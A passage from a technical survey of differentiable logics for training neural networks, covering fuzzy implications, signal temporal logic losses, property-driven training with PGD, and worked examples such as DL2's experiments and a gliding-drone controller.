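Gödel's R-implication can never lower a premise. Goguen's can if c is above 0, but it pushes the conclusion hardest when the premise is almost certainly false. Kleene-Dienes makes an all-or-nothing choice between the two corrections. Reichenbach's pushes are graded, with strength a on the conclusion and 1 − c on the premise, so they follow both kinds of reasoning. (Flinkow and colleagues write that the Łukasiewicz implication can never lower the premise, but their own table of derivatives shows that it does whenever a > c.)

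In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments, a network had labels for 1% of the MNIST digits and learned from the rest through rules such as "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit". Training on the labels alone reached 95.2% accuracy. Adding the rules under product logic gave 96.5% with the Reichenbach implication and 94.8% with Goguen's. With Reichenbach's, 92% of the gradient went to premises. With Goguen's, only 4% of the gradient on conclusions pushed toward statements that were true, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Reichenbach's is an S-implication, but another S-implication, Yager's with p = 2, lowered accuracy to 77.7%.

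These rules use probabilities as truth values, and a probability can usually move both ways. But once a comparison "x ≤ y" holds with some margin, its truth value stays at 1 under small changes, so its gradient is zero. Consider the rule "if the first score is at least 1.8, the third must be at least the second", again with scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0). The premise has the value 1 and the conclusion 0.8. Every implication in this section then gives 0.8, and the gradient moves only the second and third scores. Whichever operator is used, training cannot lower the first score to make the premise false.

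The operators differ only where the premise is already false. If the first score falls to 1.7, the rule holds, but the premise still has the value 0.971 and the Reichenbach implication gives 0.806 instead of 1, so its loss keeps pushing the first score down. This may be partly why networks in Flinkow and colleagues' experiments tended to satisfy implications by making the premises false.

One can avoid the flat premise by handling negation as DL2 does, rewriting the rule as "the first score is below 1.8, or the third is at least the second" before assigning truth values. The rule is then completely true once the first score drops below 1.8. At the original scores, the two parts have values 0.947 and 0.8, and the product disjunction gives 0.989. But its slope is 0.2 with respect to the first part and only 0.05 with respect to the second, so training mostly lowers the first score, as it does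 with DL2.

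## Signal temporal logic: losses for behaviour over time

The specifications in the previous sections constrain a network's output at a single moment. A network that steers a robot must also meet requirements on a sequence of states, such as "always keep the distance to the obstacle above 2" or "reach the goal within 10 steps". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, can express such requirements.

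### Robustness values

An STL formula describes a signal, which is a list of states sampled at successive times. The smallest formulas compare some function of the current state with a constant. Larger formulas use "and", "or" and "not", plus three temporal operators that look ahead over a time window. Papers on STL call the truth value "robustness", which has nothing to do with a classifier's robustness to small changes in an image. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, give the standard rules, written here with r(A) for the robustness of A:

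| Formula | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | the current value of f exceeds c | f − c |
| not A | A is false | −r(A) |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of r(A) and r(B) |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of r(A) and r(B) |
| always A | A holds at every time in the window | the smallest r(A) in the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some time in the window | the largest r(A) in the window |
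| A until B | B holds at some time t in the window, and A holds from the start of the window through t | the largest value, over all t, of min(r(B) at t, smallest r(A) up to t) |

A positive value implies that the formula is true and a negative value implies that it is false, which follows by induction on the formula. When the value is zero, Chevallier and colleagues leave the formula's truth undecided, while others count it as true or as false.

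Suppose a robot takes four steps past an obstacle toward a goal. It must always stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle and must eventually come within 1 metre of the goal.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Margin for "above 2" | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Distance to goal | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Margin for "within 1" | −7.0 | −4.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

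The "always" part has robustness 0.4, the smallest margin in its row, and the "eventually" part has −0.2, the largest in its row. Their conjunction has robustness −0.2, which means the robot violates the specification by stopping 0.2 metres short.

An example of an "until" formula is "stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle until within 1.5 metres of the goal". The goal condition first holds at step 3, with a margin of 0.1, and its margin rises to 0.3 at step 4. The smallest obstacle margin up to either step is 0.4. Each step's candidate value is the smaller of its goal margin and 0.4, which gives 0.1 and 0.3. The robustness is the larger candidate, 0.3.

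### Smoothing, and what happens to the sign

The exact rules share the main fault of Gödel's minimum. In the robot example, only the distance to the goal at step 4 receives a gradient. The robot was nearly as close to the goal at step 3, and it only narrowly cleared the obstacle, but neither affects the gradient.

For linear systems, a mixed-integer program can maximise the exact robustness, but Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, note that its cost grows exponentially with the number of conditions and time steps. Many researchers therefore replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions. The most common choice is log-sum-exp, which for values a₁, …, aₘ is

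smooth maximum = (1/k) ln(Σ e^(k aᵢ)), smooth minimum = −(1/k) ln(Σ e^(−k aᵢ)).

A larger k brings both closer to the exact functions. Each differs from the exact value by at most ln(m)/k, and the error is greatest when all values are equal. With 500 time steps and k = 10, the error can reach 0.62.

The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum. For the obstacle margins with k = 1, it gives −0.49 instead of 0.4, so a requirement that holds looks violated. But the gradient reaches every time step, with 41% of it at step 2 and 34% at step 3.

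The smooth maximum has the more dangerous error, since it is never below the true maximum. With k = 1, the "eventually" part of the example rises from −0.2 to 0.48. The robot never reaches the goal, yet the value is positive. Two remedies exist. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control*, a paper from 2026, subtracts the largest possible error, which is ln(2)/k for a disjunction of two parts and would be ln(5)/k for five time steps. Gilpin and colleagues instead use an average in which larger values get exponentially larger weights:

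softmax-weighted average = Σ aᵢ e^(k aᵢ) / Σ e^(k aᵢ).

An average cannot exceed the largest value, so this also stays at or below the true maximum.

| Value of "eventually within 1 metre" | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Log-sum-exp minus ln(5)/k | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Softmax-weighted average | −0.45 | −0.22 |

Gilpin and colleagues combine the weighted average with the log-sum-exp minimum, so every step underestimates, and a positive result guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula. They first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single comparisons, because negating an underestimate would turn it into an overestimate. A trajectory that satisfies the formula can still get a negative result, like the −0.49 above.

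The weighted average can fall when one of the margins rises, unlike the shifted log-sum-exp. With k = 1, the slope of the weighted average with respect to the margin is 0.64 at step 4, 0.44 at step 3 and −0.05 at step 2. Raising a value well below the average gives it more weight, which can lower the average. Gradient ascent would therefore move the robot slightly away from the goal at step 2. The slopes of log-sum-exp are all positive, and subtracting a constant does not change them.

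### The Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, designed a conjunction for learning. They wanted its sign to correctly indicate both satisfaction and violation. They also wanted shadow-lifting, a term they chose because, under the minimum, the smallest value overshadows all the others.

Let ρ₁, …, ρ_M be the robustness values of the parts, let m be the smallest of them, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. With a parameter ν > 0, the conjunction is

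- Σ m e^(dᵢ) e^(ν dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν dᵢ) if m < 0,
- Σ ρᵢ e^(−ν dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν dᵢ) if m > 0,
- 0 if m = 0.

Both sums are weighted averages in which the smallest value has weight 1 and the others have less. When m is negative, the factor e^(dᵢ) replaces each ρᵢ with a negative number between m and ρᵢ, so large positive parts cannot outweigh a violation. Negating the parts, taking their conjunction and negating the result gives a disjunction. "Always" is a conjunction over time steps, and "eventually" is a disjunction over them.

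In the running example, the third of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) should be the largest. The two comparisons have robustness 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 and 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. So m = −1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = −0.5. With ν = 3, the conjunction is

−(1 + e^(−0.5) e^(−1.5)) / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = −1.135 / 1.223 = −0.928,

and the logical loss is 0.928. Listing the first comparison twice, which raised the DL2 loss from 1.5 to 2.5, raises this one only to 0.961. Doubling all the scores doubles the loss, so a change of units common to all the parts does not alter their relative influence.

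| ν | Conjunction | Slope for the first comparison | Slope for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.851 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 3 | −0.928 | 0.96 | −0.07 |
| 10 | −0.997 | 1.01 | −0.02 |

At ν = 3, the slope for the second comparison is negative, so improving that comparison makes the conjunction worse. With two violated parts at this setting, this happens whenever the smaller shortfall is less than about 63% of the larger. Varnai and Dimarogonas acknowledge that their conjunction is not monotone, and show that no conjunction can be monotone and also have all six properties they asked for. Under those properties, the value has to rise at first as one part improves, then return to the minimum as that part goes to infinity.

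Their definition of shadow-lifting only concerns points where all the parts are equal, so the negative slope does not contradict their claim. At those points, each of the M parts has a slope of exactly 1/M. Affeldt and colleagues found that the original proof of this was incomplete and supplied the missing cases in a proof assistant. They also proved that the conjunction converges to the minimum as ν grows. Flinkow and colleagues define shadow-lifting as strict increase in every part and list this conjunction as having it, but the running example is a counterexample.

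The name "STL" is also confusing. Several papers that compare differentiable logics, including those by Flinkow and colleagues and by Affeldt and colleagues, use it for the Varnai–Dimarogonas connectives without any temporal operators. Ślusarz and colleagues describe this logic as covering only the propositional fragment. In these papers, "t ≤ t′" has the value t′ − t, and conjunction combines comparisons about one output of the network. A verification score for "STL" on an image classifier is therefore not evidence about trajectories. It also does not reflect standard STL, which uses minimum and maximum as its connectives. Affeldt and colleagues treat those connectives as a separate logic, STL∞.

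### Back-propagating through a simulation

Training a neural controller requires a differentiable model of the system it controls. The simulation starts from a state x₀. At each step, the controller computes a command uₜ from the current state xₜ, and the model computes the next state from both. After the last step, evaluating the STL formula on the trajectory gives a robustness value. Backpropagation through every simulated step then gives the gradient of that value with respect to the controller's weights, which are the same at each step.

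For example, a robot whose controller has a single weight θ starts 8 metres from its goal and covers a fraction θ of the remaining distance at each step. After four steps, the distance is 8(1 − θ)⁴. With θ = 0.4 this is 1.037 metres, so "eventually within 1 metre" has robustness 1 − 1.037 = −0.037. The derivative of the robustness with respect to θ is 32(1 − θ)³ = 6.91, and each of the four steps contributes 1.73 of this. Raising θ to 0.41 reduces the final distance to 0.969 metres, so the robot satisfies the formula.

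The exact maximum was enough here, even though it selects only the last state, because that state depends on all the earlier moves. The lack of gradient at other time steps is therefore a smaller problem for a controller than for a method that adjusts each point of a path separately. It is still a problem when the formula has several parts, because the minimum passes gradient to only one of them.

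A controller that succeeds from one starting state may fail from others, so *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) simulates a batch of trajectories from new starting states at each training step. Its controller also has a final layer that enforces safety constraints on the commands, so it does not rely on the loss alone.

Computing the robustness of long trajectories can take a lot of time and memory. Leung and colleagues introduced STLCG, a widely used tool, in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020). It works through the signal one step at a time, which limits parallel computation. Its successor, *STLCG++* (2025), processes all the time steps at once. On a graphics processor, it was faster than STLCG on all six formulas tested, with signals of up to 512 steps, but it uses more memory. *ScanSTL* (2026) points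 out that when the time windows grow with the signal, storage is quadratic in the signal's length for "always" and "eventually" and cubic for "until". For 512 steps, that is about 262,000 entries for "always" or "eventually" and 134 million for "until". *ScanSTL* reorganises the calculation so that both work and storage grow linearly.

### A robot that has to keep visiting two places

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their conjunction on a simulated robot that could move in any direction at speeds up to 1. It started midway between two circular regions of radius 0.2. For every moment in the first 6 seconds, the robot had to visit each region within the following 4 seconds, while keeping its energy use low. The simulation lasted 10 seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds. The search could end in either of two patterns of movement, one of which required more speed than the robot had.

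The learning method did not use the gradient of the robustness. It tried out random variations of the controller, simulated each one and moved toward those with the lowest cost. The controller was not a neural network either. It combined a fixed feedback rule, which could guide the robot toward the feasible pattern, with learned commands for each point in time. The team ran each combination of conjunction and guidance 25 times, with ν = 3 for the new one. This is the share of runs that found a feasible solution:

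| Conjunction | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic-geometric mean, an earlier alternative, preserves the sign and gives credit for every part, but it is not smooth everywhere. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect it did badly because it rewards large improvements in single parts too much.

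Among successful runs, the new conjunction satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum. Without guidance, however, the minimum succeeded 21 times and the new conjunction only 15. The experiment suggests that shadow-lifting can speed up a search that is already heading toward a good solution. It does not show that shadow-lifting helps find one, or how the conjunction performs when a neural controller learns by back-propagation.

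### GradSTL: a machine-checked implementation

Errors in the code for a logical loss are hard to notice because training may still appear to work. Chevallier and colleagues defined their smooth robustness function and its derivative in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and proved properties of both. Isabelle then generated the code, and PyTorch can call it like any other differentiable function.

GradSTL supports nested temporal operators, "until" and irregularly spaced samples, whereas STLCG and STLCG++ assume equal spacing. It handles irregular spacing by subtracting the elapsed time from both ends of the time window as it moves through the signal. A sample counts if the shifted window includes zero. Suppose a condition must hold at some time between 5 and 10 seconds after the first sample, and the samples are at 0, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.7 seconds. At 3.9 seconds the window is 1.1 to 6.1, so that sample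 doesn't count. At 7.7 seconds it is −2.7 to 2.3, so that sample does.

The smoothing is log-sum-exp, with a parameter γ that plays the role of 1/k. The first of the two main theorems is soundness: if the robustness tends to a positive number as γ goes to 0, the formula is true, and if it tends to a negative number, the formula is false. This theorem doesn't cover the robustness at a fixed γ, which is the value used in training. By the second theorem, the computed derivative is correct for every γ above 0, so this result does apply during training.

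The smooth rule for "always", at least as printed, can also understate violations. At every sample but the last, it takes the smooth maximum of the margin and the time left until the window opens. Half a second after the window opens, that time is −0.5, so a margin of −3 counts as about −0.5 when γ is small. The sign is right, but the size now reflects seconds instead of metres. Even with γ = 1, the slope with respect to the margin is only 0.08 here, so serious violations early in a window have little influence on training.

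In the case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It has to spend 5 seconds each at the cabinet and the bedside, obey a speed limit and avoid the desk, the chair and the bed. The initial path consisted of straight lines that ignored the obstacles. Chevallier and colleagues sampled it at 50 points, more densely where a collision seemed likely, and after 500 optimisation steps the path satisfied the formula.

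The optimiser moved the points of this one path directly and trained no network, so the study shows that the gradients are usable but not that a controller learns to handle new situations. The formula also constrains only the sampled points, so the robot could still clip the corner of a desk between two of them.

### From simulated runs to proofs

Positive robustness on a simulated trajectory shows that the specification holds for that starting state, at the sampled times and in that model. Proving this for a whole set of starting states is harder than verifying a classifier, because the network's output affects its next input, and any imprecision in the verifier's bounds can grow with every step. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports that methods for such proofs still scale poorly to systems with many state variables and to long time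 horizons, and that their use during training is relatively unexplored. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) refers readers to the ARCH-COMP competition, whose reports survey tools for verifying neural control loops.

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes another approach, in which a second network serves as a certificate. Proof rules give the conditions the certificate must meet for the temporal specification to hold. Training fits the certificate to sampled behaviour of the system, and an SMT solver then checks the conditions against the full mathematical model. The method can also produce a controller along with the certificate. The proof does not depend on which trajectories were sampled in training, but it requires a model that the solver can handle.

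## Training over a whole input region

The losses described so far apply to a single input or simulated run, but a specification covers a whole region of inputs. Training cannot evaluate a loss at infinitely many points, so it concentrates on the worst input that a search can find. Property-driven training has a min-max objective, in which the optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise the prediction loss plus λ times the maximum logical loss over the region.

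The maximum stands in for "for all" because a specification that holds at the worst input in the region holds at every other input. In each training step, an inner search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to find one with a high loss. An outer step then keeps that input fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss there. Each training step needs a new search because the worst input may change when the weights do.

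This structure is older than differentiable logics. Adversarial training, a standard way to make image classifiers more robust, uses the prediction loss in both parts. *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, points out that this ties the method to one definition of robustness. If a logical loss replaces the prediction loss, the same procedure can train toward any specification that the logic can translate.

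The usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the training example or a random point in the region, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights, and takes a small step that increases the loss. If the step leaves the region, PGD moves to the nearest point inside. It repeats this for a number of steps. PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, so implementations often run it from several random starts and keep the point with the highest loss. Because it can still miss the worst point, the training loss can understate the worst violation in the region but never overstate it.

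### DL2's training algorithm

Fischer and colleagues seek weights that maximise the probability that a random example x satisfies the constraint φ for every z. This is the same as minimising the probability that some z violates φ. The problem then splits between an adversary, which searches for a z, and an optimiser, which searches for weights. By the theorem that a DL2 loss is zero exactly when its constraint holds, z violates φ exactly when the loss L(not φ) is zero. The adversary can therefore search by minimising this loss.

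Their example is the constraint "if z is within ε of x in every pixel, the score of the correct label at z is above δ". Its negation requires z to be within ε of x and the score to be at most δ, and DL2 translates this into

max(largest pixel change − ε, 0) + max(score − δ, 0).

The two terms can differ greatly in size. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, the first term is at most 0.7, while the second could easily be 8. Fischer and colleagues note that gradient methods then greedily reduce one term and neglect the other. The search might, for example, lower the score by leaving the region, but an input outside the region is not a counterexample.

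DL2 avoids this by taking the region out of the loss and enforcing it through projection. For this region, projection just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.5 and a step takes it to 0.9, projection puts it back to 0.8. The search then has only the score left to reduce. The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the DL2 paper, works as follows:

1. Split "not φ" into a region B and a remaining condition ψ. In the example, B is the epsilon-cube around x and ψ is "the score is at most δ".
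2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. For each example, run PGD inside B to make L(ψ) as small as possible. Call the result z*.
4. Compute L(φ) at z*, and take a gradient step on the weights with z* held constant. In the experiments, the loss also includes cross-entropy on the labelled data.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

DL2 does this for convex regions that are fast to project onto, such as line segments and balls under the common distance measures. When a constraint has no "for all" beyond the training data, DL2 needs no adversary and evaluates the loss directly.

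In step 4, the loss should come from the conclusion alone, because projection already guarantees that z* is in the region. Taken literally, L(φ) is the loss of the whole implication, which DL2 translates as the loss of "z is outside the region" times the loss of the conclusion. If z* is at distance 0.29 from x and ε is 0.3, the first factor is 0.01, so the weights would barely change. In their experiments, Fischer and colleagues write the robustness constraint with the region inside the "for all", which leaves only the conclusion to be translated into a loss.

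### Two ways to search for a violation

Later frameworks usually describe the inner search as maximising the loss of the property, whereas DL2 minimises the loss of its negation. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) even attributes the maximising form to Fischer and colleagues. Both forms would find a violation whenever one exists if the search were perfect, but they can behave very differently with a gradient search.

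Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes f(x) = 1.1 − 2|x − 0.8|. Two ReLUs are enough to compute this function. The property is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the region. The function peaks at 1.1 when x = 0.8, and the property fails only between 0.75 and 0.85. The DL2 loss of the property is max(f(x) − 1, 0). The loss of its negation is max(1 − f(x), 0), plus a constant ξ when f(x) = 1.

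| Starting point | f(x) | Loss of the property | Its slope | Loss of the negation | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −2 |
| x = 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 0.30 the property holds, so its loss is 0 and has no slope. A search that maximises this loss stays at 0.30, and the outer step has no loss to reduce. The negation's loss measures how far the property is from failing, so it still has a slope there. Minimising it in five steps of 0.1 takes the search to x = 0.8, where it finds the violation.

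Starting from x = 0.76, the other search does better. The negation already holds there, so DL2's search stops at a violation of 0.02, while the other search continues to the peak, where the violation is 0.1. DL2's search is therefore better at finding a violation but worse at finding the largest one, which the min-max objective requires.

Random restarts help the maximising search as long as violations are not too rare. In the example, violations fill a tenth of the region, so 30 random starts would all miss them only about 4% of the time. But if a violation filled a tenth of the range in each of six inputs, only one start in a million would land in it. The flat loss is probably more of a problem late in training, when only narrow violations remain, than early on, when violations are common.

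The same contrast appears when a property has several comparisons. Suppose training has changed the running example's scores at some input from (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.5, 2.0), so the third score is now the largest, as required. The property's DL2 loss is 0 and has no gradient. The negation is "the third score is below the first, or below the second", and its loss is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Minimising this loss pushes the second score up with strength 1.0 and the first with strength 0.5, so the search mostly raises the second score, which is closer to the third.

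Fuzzy comparisons also have zero gradient wherever they hold. Negating the truth value does not help, because if a property has truth value a, its loss is 1 − a and its negation's loss is a, so minimising the negation's loss is the same as maximising the property's loss. A nonzero gradient requires negating the comparison itself, as DL2 does, so that "f(x) ≤ 1" becomes "f(x) > 1", and then giving the new comparison its own truth value.

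A signed loss solves both problems. The value f(x) − 1 has a slope of 2 at both starting points, so maximising it leads to the peak from either one. The Varnai–Dimarogonas connectives and quantitative linear logic use such signed values. In their paper on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues argue that the inner search needs a gradient even where the constraint currently holds, and suggest this as one reason signed losses did better than DL2 in their tests. They suggest a second reason, that the range of a signed loss better matches cross-entropy, but their experiments do not separate the two.

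### DL2's supervised experiments

In 2019, Fischer and colleagues tested the full procedure with four kinds of "global" constraint, their name for constraints that go beyond the training inputs:

- Robustness: the correct label keeps a high probability for every valid image within 0.3 of the original in each pixel.
- Lipschitz: for any two inputs near two given images, the outputs differ by less than a constant times the difference between the inputs.
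- Similarity: near a picture of a car, for example, "truck" scores higher than "dog" by a margin.
- Segment: on the line between two nearby images with different labels, the output probabilities change roughly in proportion to the position on the line.

In each pair of percentages, the first is for a network trained on data alone and the second for one trained with DL2. The last column compares the time per epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

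| Constraint | Dataset | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Time with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 | 61× |
| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 | 38× |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 | 10× |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 | 6× |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 | 53× |
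| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 | 7× |
| Similarity | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 | 11× |
| Segment | MNIST | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 | 7× |
| Segment | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58 → 87.77 | 21.24 → 53.16 | 2× |

The paper describes the slowdown as roughly tenfold, which fits CIFAR-10 better than the other datasets. Much of the variation probably comes from the number of PGD steps, each of which requires a forward and backward pass through the network. The robustness runs used 50 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Constraints on the training inputs alone need no search and only about doubled the training time.

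These results showed that one general procedure could train for different constraints, but Fischer and colleagues used no verifier, so the percentages in the constraint column are not proofs. They don't explain how they measured global constraints, though a figure of 0.00% for an accurate classifier suggests they used an attack, since random perturbations seldom cause so many violations. So 99.96% means that a search found no violation around 99.96% of the images.

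The robustness figures are hard to accept even as attack results. The paper lists a threshold of 0.52 for the logarithm of the correct label's probability, but that logarithm cannot be positive. A minus sign is probably missing, which would make the required probability about 0.59. Every misclassified image would then violate the constraint even before it is perturbed, because its correct label has a probability below one half. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 7.82% of images, so it could satisfy the constraint on at most 92.18% of them, yet the paper reports 99.95%. Perhaps the constraint used the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, or the two figures were measured on different images. Otherwise, the search missed violations at the original, unperturbed images.

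### From epsilon-cubes to boxes

Most of this work on images uses epsilon-cubes, which allow every input to change by up to the same amount. This suits pixels, which all have the same scale, better than the inputs to a controller, which might include a speed, an angle and a position in metres. Text is also difficult, since the cube around a sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence.

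In their *General Framework* paper, Flinkow and colleagues therefore train on hyper-rectangles, or boxes, which have a separate lower bound lᵢ and upper bound uᵢ for each input. An epsilon-cube is the special case where lᵢ = xᵢ − ε and uᵢ = xᵢ + ε. For a pixel at 0.05 with ε = 0.1, the bounds would be −0.05 and 0.15, and restricting the region to valid images raises the lower bound to 0. Each data point can have its own box, or one global box can apply to all of them. Projection still takes little computation, because PGD only has to clip each input to its own bounds.

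The ACAS Xu property φ₂, which concerns distant and slow intruders, defines a global box. Its precondition sets three of the bounds, and the limits of the network's normal input range set the rest.

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 ft | normal maximum |
| First angle | normal minimum | normal maximum |
| Second angle | normal minimum | normal maximum |
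| Aircraft's own speed | 1,145 ft/s | normal maximum |
| Intruder's speed | normal minimum | 60 ft/s |

Flinkow and colleagues' formula sets 60 feet per second as the lower bound on the intruder's speed and leaves every upper bound at its maximum. A network trained on that box would learn about fast intruders, although φ₂ is about slow ones. The mistake did not affect their experiments, which exclude ACAS Xu because its training data are not public.

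A global property does not depend on the data point, so the inner search solves the same problem for every example in a batch, and only the starting points differ. For φ₂, it also matters whether the search uses the loss of the property or of its negation. The DL2 loss of φ₂ is 0 and flat as soon as one of the four other scores exceeds the score for "clear of conflict". The negation requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at least as high as all four, so its loss is the sum of the amounts by which the others exceed it. This gives the search a gradient toward lowering the scores that are still too high.

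### Regions that are not boxes

If two conditions each define a box, "and" gives their overlap, which is another box or empty. "Or" and "not" generally do not give a box. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 4 and the precondition is "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3". The smallest box that contains both parts is the whole range, so training on it would also impose the requirement on values between 1 and 3, where the specification does not apply.

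Flinkow and colleagues define the region for "or" as a union and the region for "not" as a complement, but their software stores one lower and one upper bound per input, so it can represent only a single box. Using several boxes would solve this problem. A specification with the precondition "P₁ or P₂" is equivalent to two specifications with the same postcondition, one with precondition P₁ and one with P₂, so one can search each box separately and keep the worse result. The outside of a box can also be split into boxes, at most two for each input.

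Bounds that link two inputs are harder to represent with boxes. For example, "the drone is at least 2 metres above the line y = −x" means y ≥ −x + 2, so the lower bound on y depends on x. This gives the region a diagonal edge, which no finite set of boxes can match exactly. PGD itself can handle such a bound, since projecting a point onto one side of a straight line is easy. Some verifiers, including Marabou, also accept linked bounds directly, so a team may train on one region and verify another.

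### A controller for a gliding drone

The example of the line comes from *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025), which proposes small drones modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber as a test case for verification. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow the line y = −x downward. A neural network receives two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the x and y positions, and returns a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. Kessler and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

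Flinkow and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on four properties:

1. If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which makes it pitch down.
2. If the drone is within 2 metres of the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If the drone is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187, which makes it pitch up.
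4. If the drone is within 2 metres of the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

To get boxes, they replaced the drone's x position in each bound on y with the x position of a training example. The boxes are correct only if x then stays fixed during the search, but their definitions do not state this condition. If x can vary, property 1 for a training example at x = 20 applies wherever y ≥ −18. It would then require a drone at x = 5 and y = −15 to pitch down, even though that drone is 10 metres below the line.

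The printed definition of "moving fast" has another error. It requires the local x-velocity to be at most −0.3, but that velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so no input qualifies. Kessler and colleagues apply the same limit to the local y-velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04. This is presumably what the team intended.

The inner search used 50 PGD steps and 80 random restarts. The table shows constraint security and regression error, the root mean squared difference from the target output. Training on data alone gave an error of 0.00036.

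| Property | Security, data only | Security, DL2 | Security, fuzzy logic | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the line | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 0.00066 | 0.00069 |
| 2. Close to the line | 0.00% | 95.31% | 82.81–85.94% | 0.00104 | 0.00108–0.00112 |
| 3. Above the line and fast | 0.00% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 0.00123 | 0.00116 |
| 4. Smooth output | 0.00% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 0.00185 | 0.00217 |

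Both kinds of logic made violations much harder to find, but they also raised the error from 3% of the output range to between 6% and 18%. The absolute errors look tiny because the range is only 0.012 wide. Some increase is unavoidable for property 3, because Kessler and colleagues chose it as a desirable behaviour that the training data do not contain, so a network cannot both match the data and satisfy the property.

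The table is weaker evidence about which logic is better. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests there were only 64 test points. If so, the gap between DL2 and fuzzy logic on property 3 amounts to two of them. The gap on property 4 is larger, at 14 points, but Flinkow and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

Their experiments also test networks only with attacks. When Kessler and colleagues ran a verifier on networks trained with DL2 for these properties, it could prove property 1 only for drones at least 30 metres above the line. Training had aimed for 2 metres, and the figure for a network trained on data alone was 46 metres.

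## Definitions of robustness and the losses that fit them

Papers use "robustness" to small changes in an input for several different specifications. These usually share an input region, the epsilon-cube around a data point, and differ in what they require of the output. Casadio and colleagues compared four of them, and their results show that training a network to satisfy one can barely improve how well it satisfies another.

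Let x̂ be a data point with correct label y, and let x be any input within ε of it. Let f(x)ᵢ be the network's score for class i, and let ‖·‖ denote the largest change in any single component.

| Robustness | Requirement for every x in the cube | DL2 loss at x |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | max(‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ, 0) |
| Lipschitz | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ | max(‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L‖x − x̂‖, 0) |
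| Classification | f(x)_y ≥ f(x)ᵢ for every class i | sum over i of max(f(x)ᵢ − f(x)_y, 0) |
| Strong classification | f(x)_y ≥ η | max(η − f(x)_y, 0) |

The first two compare the network's outputs at x and x̂, so they don't use the label, whereas the other two depend on it.

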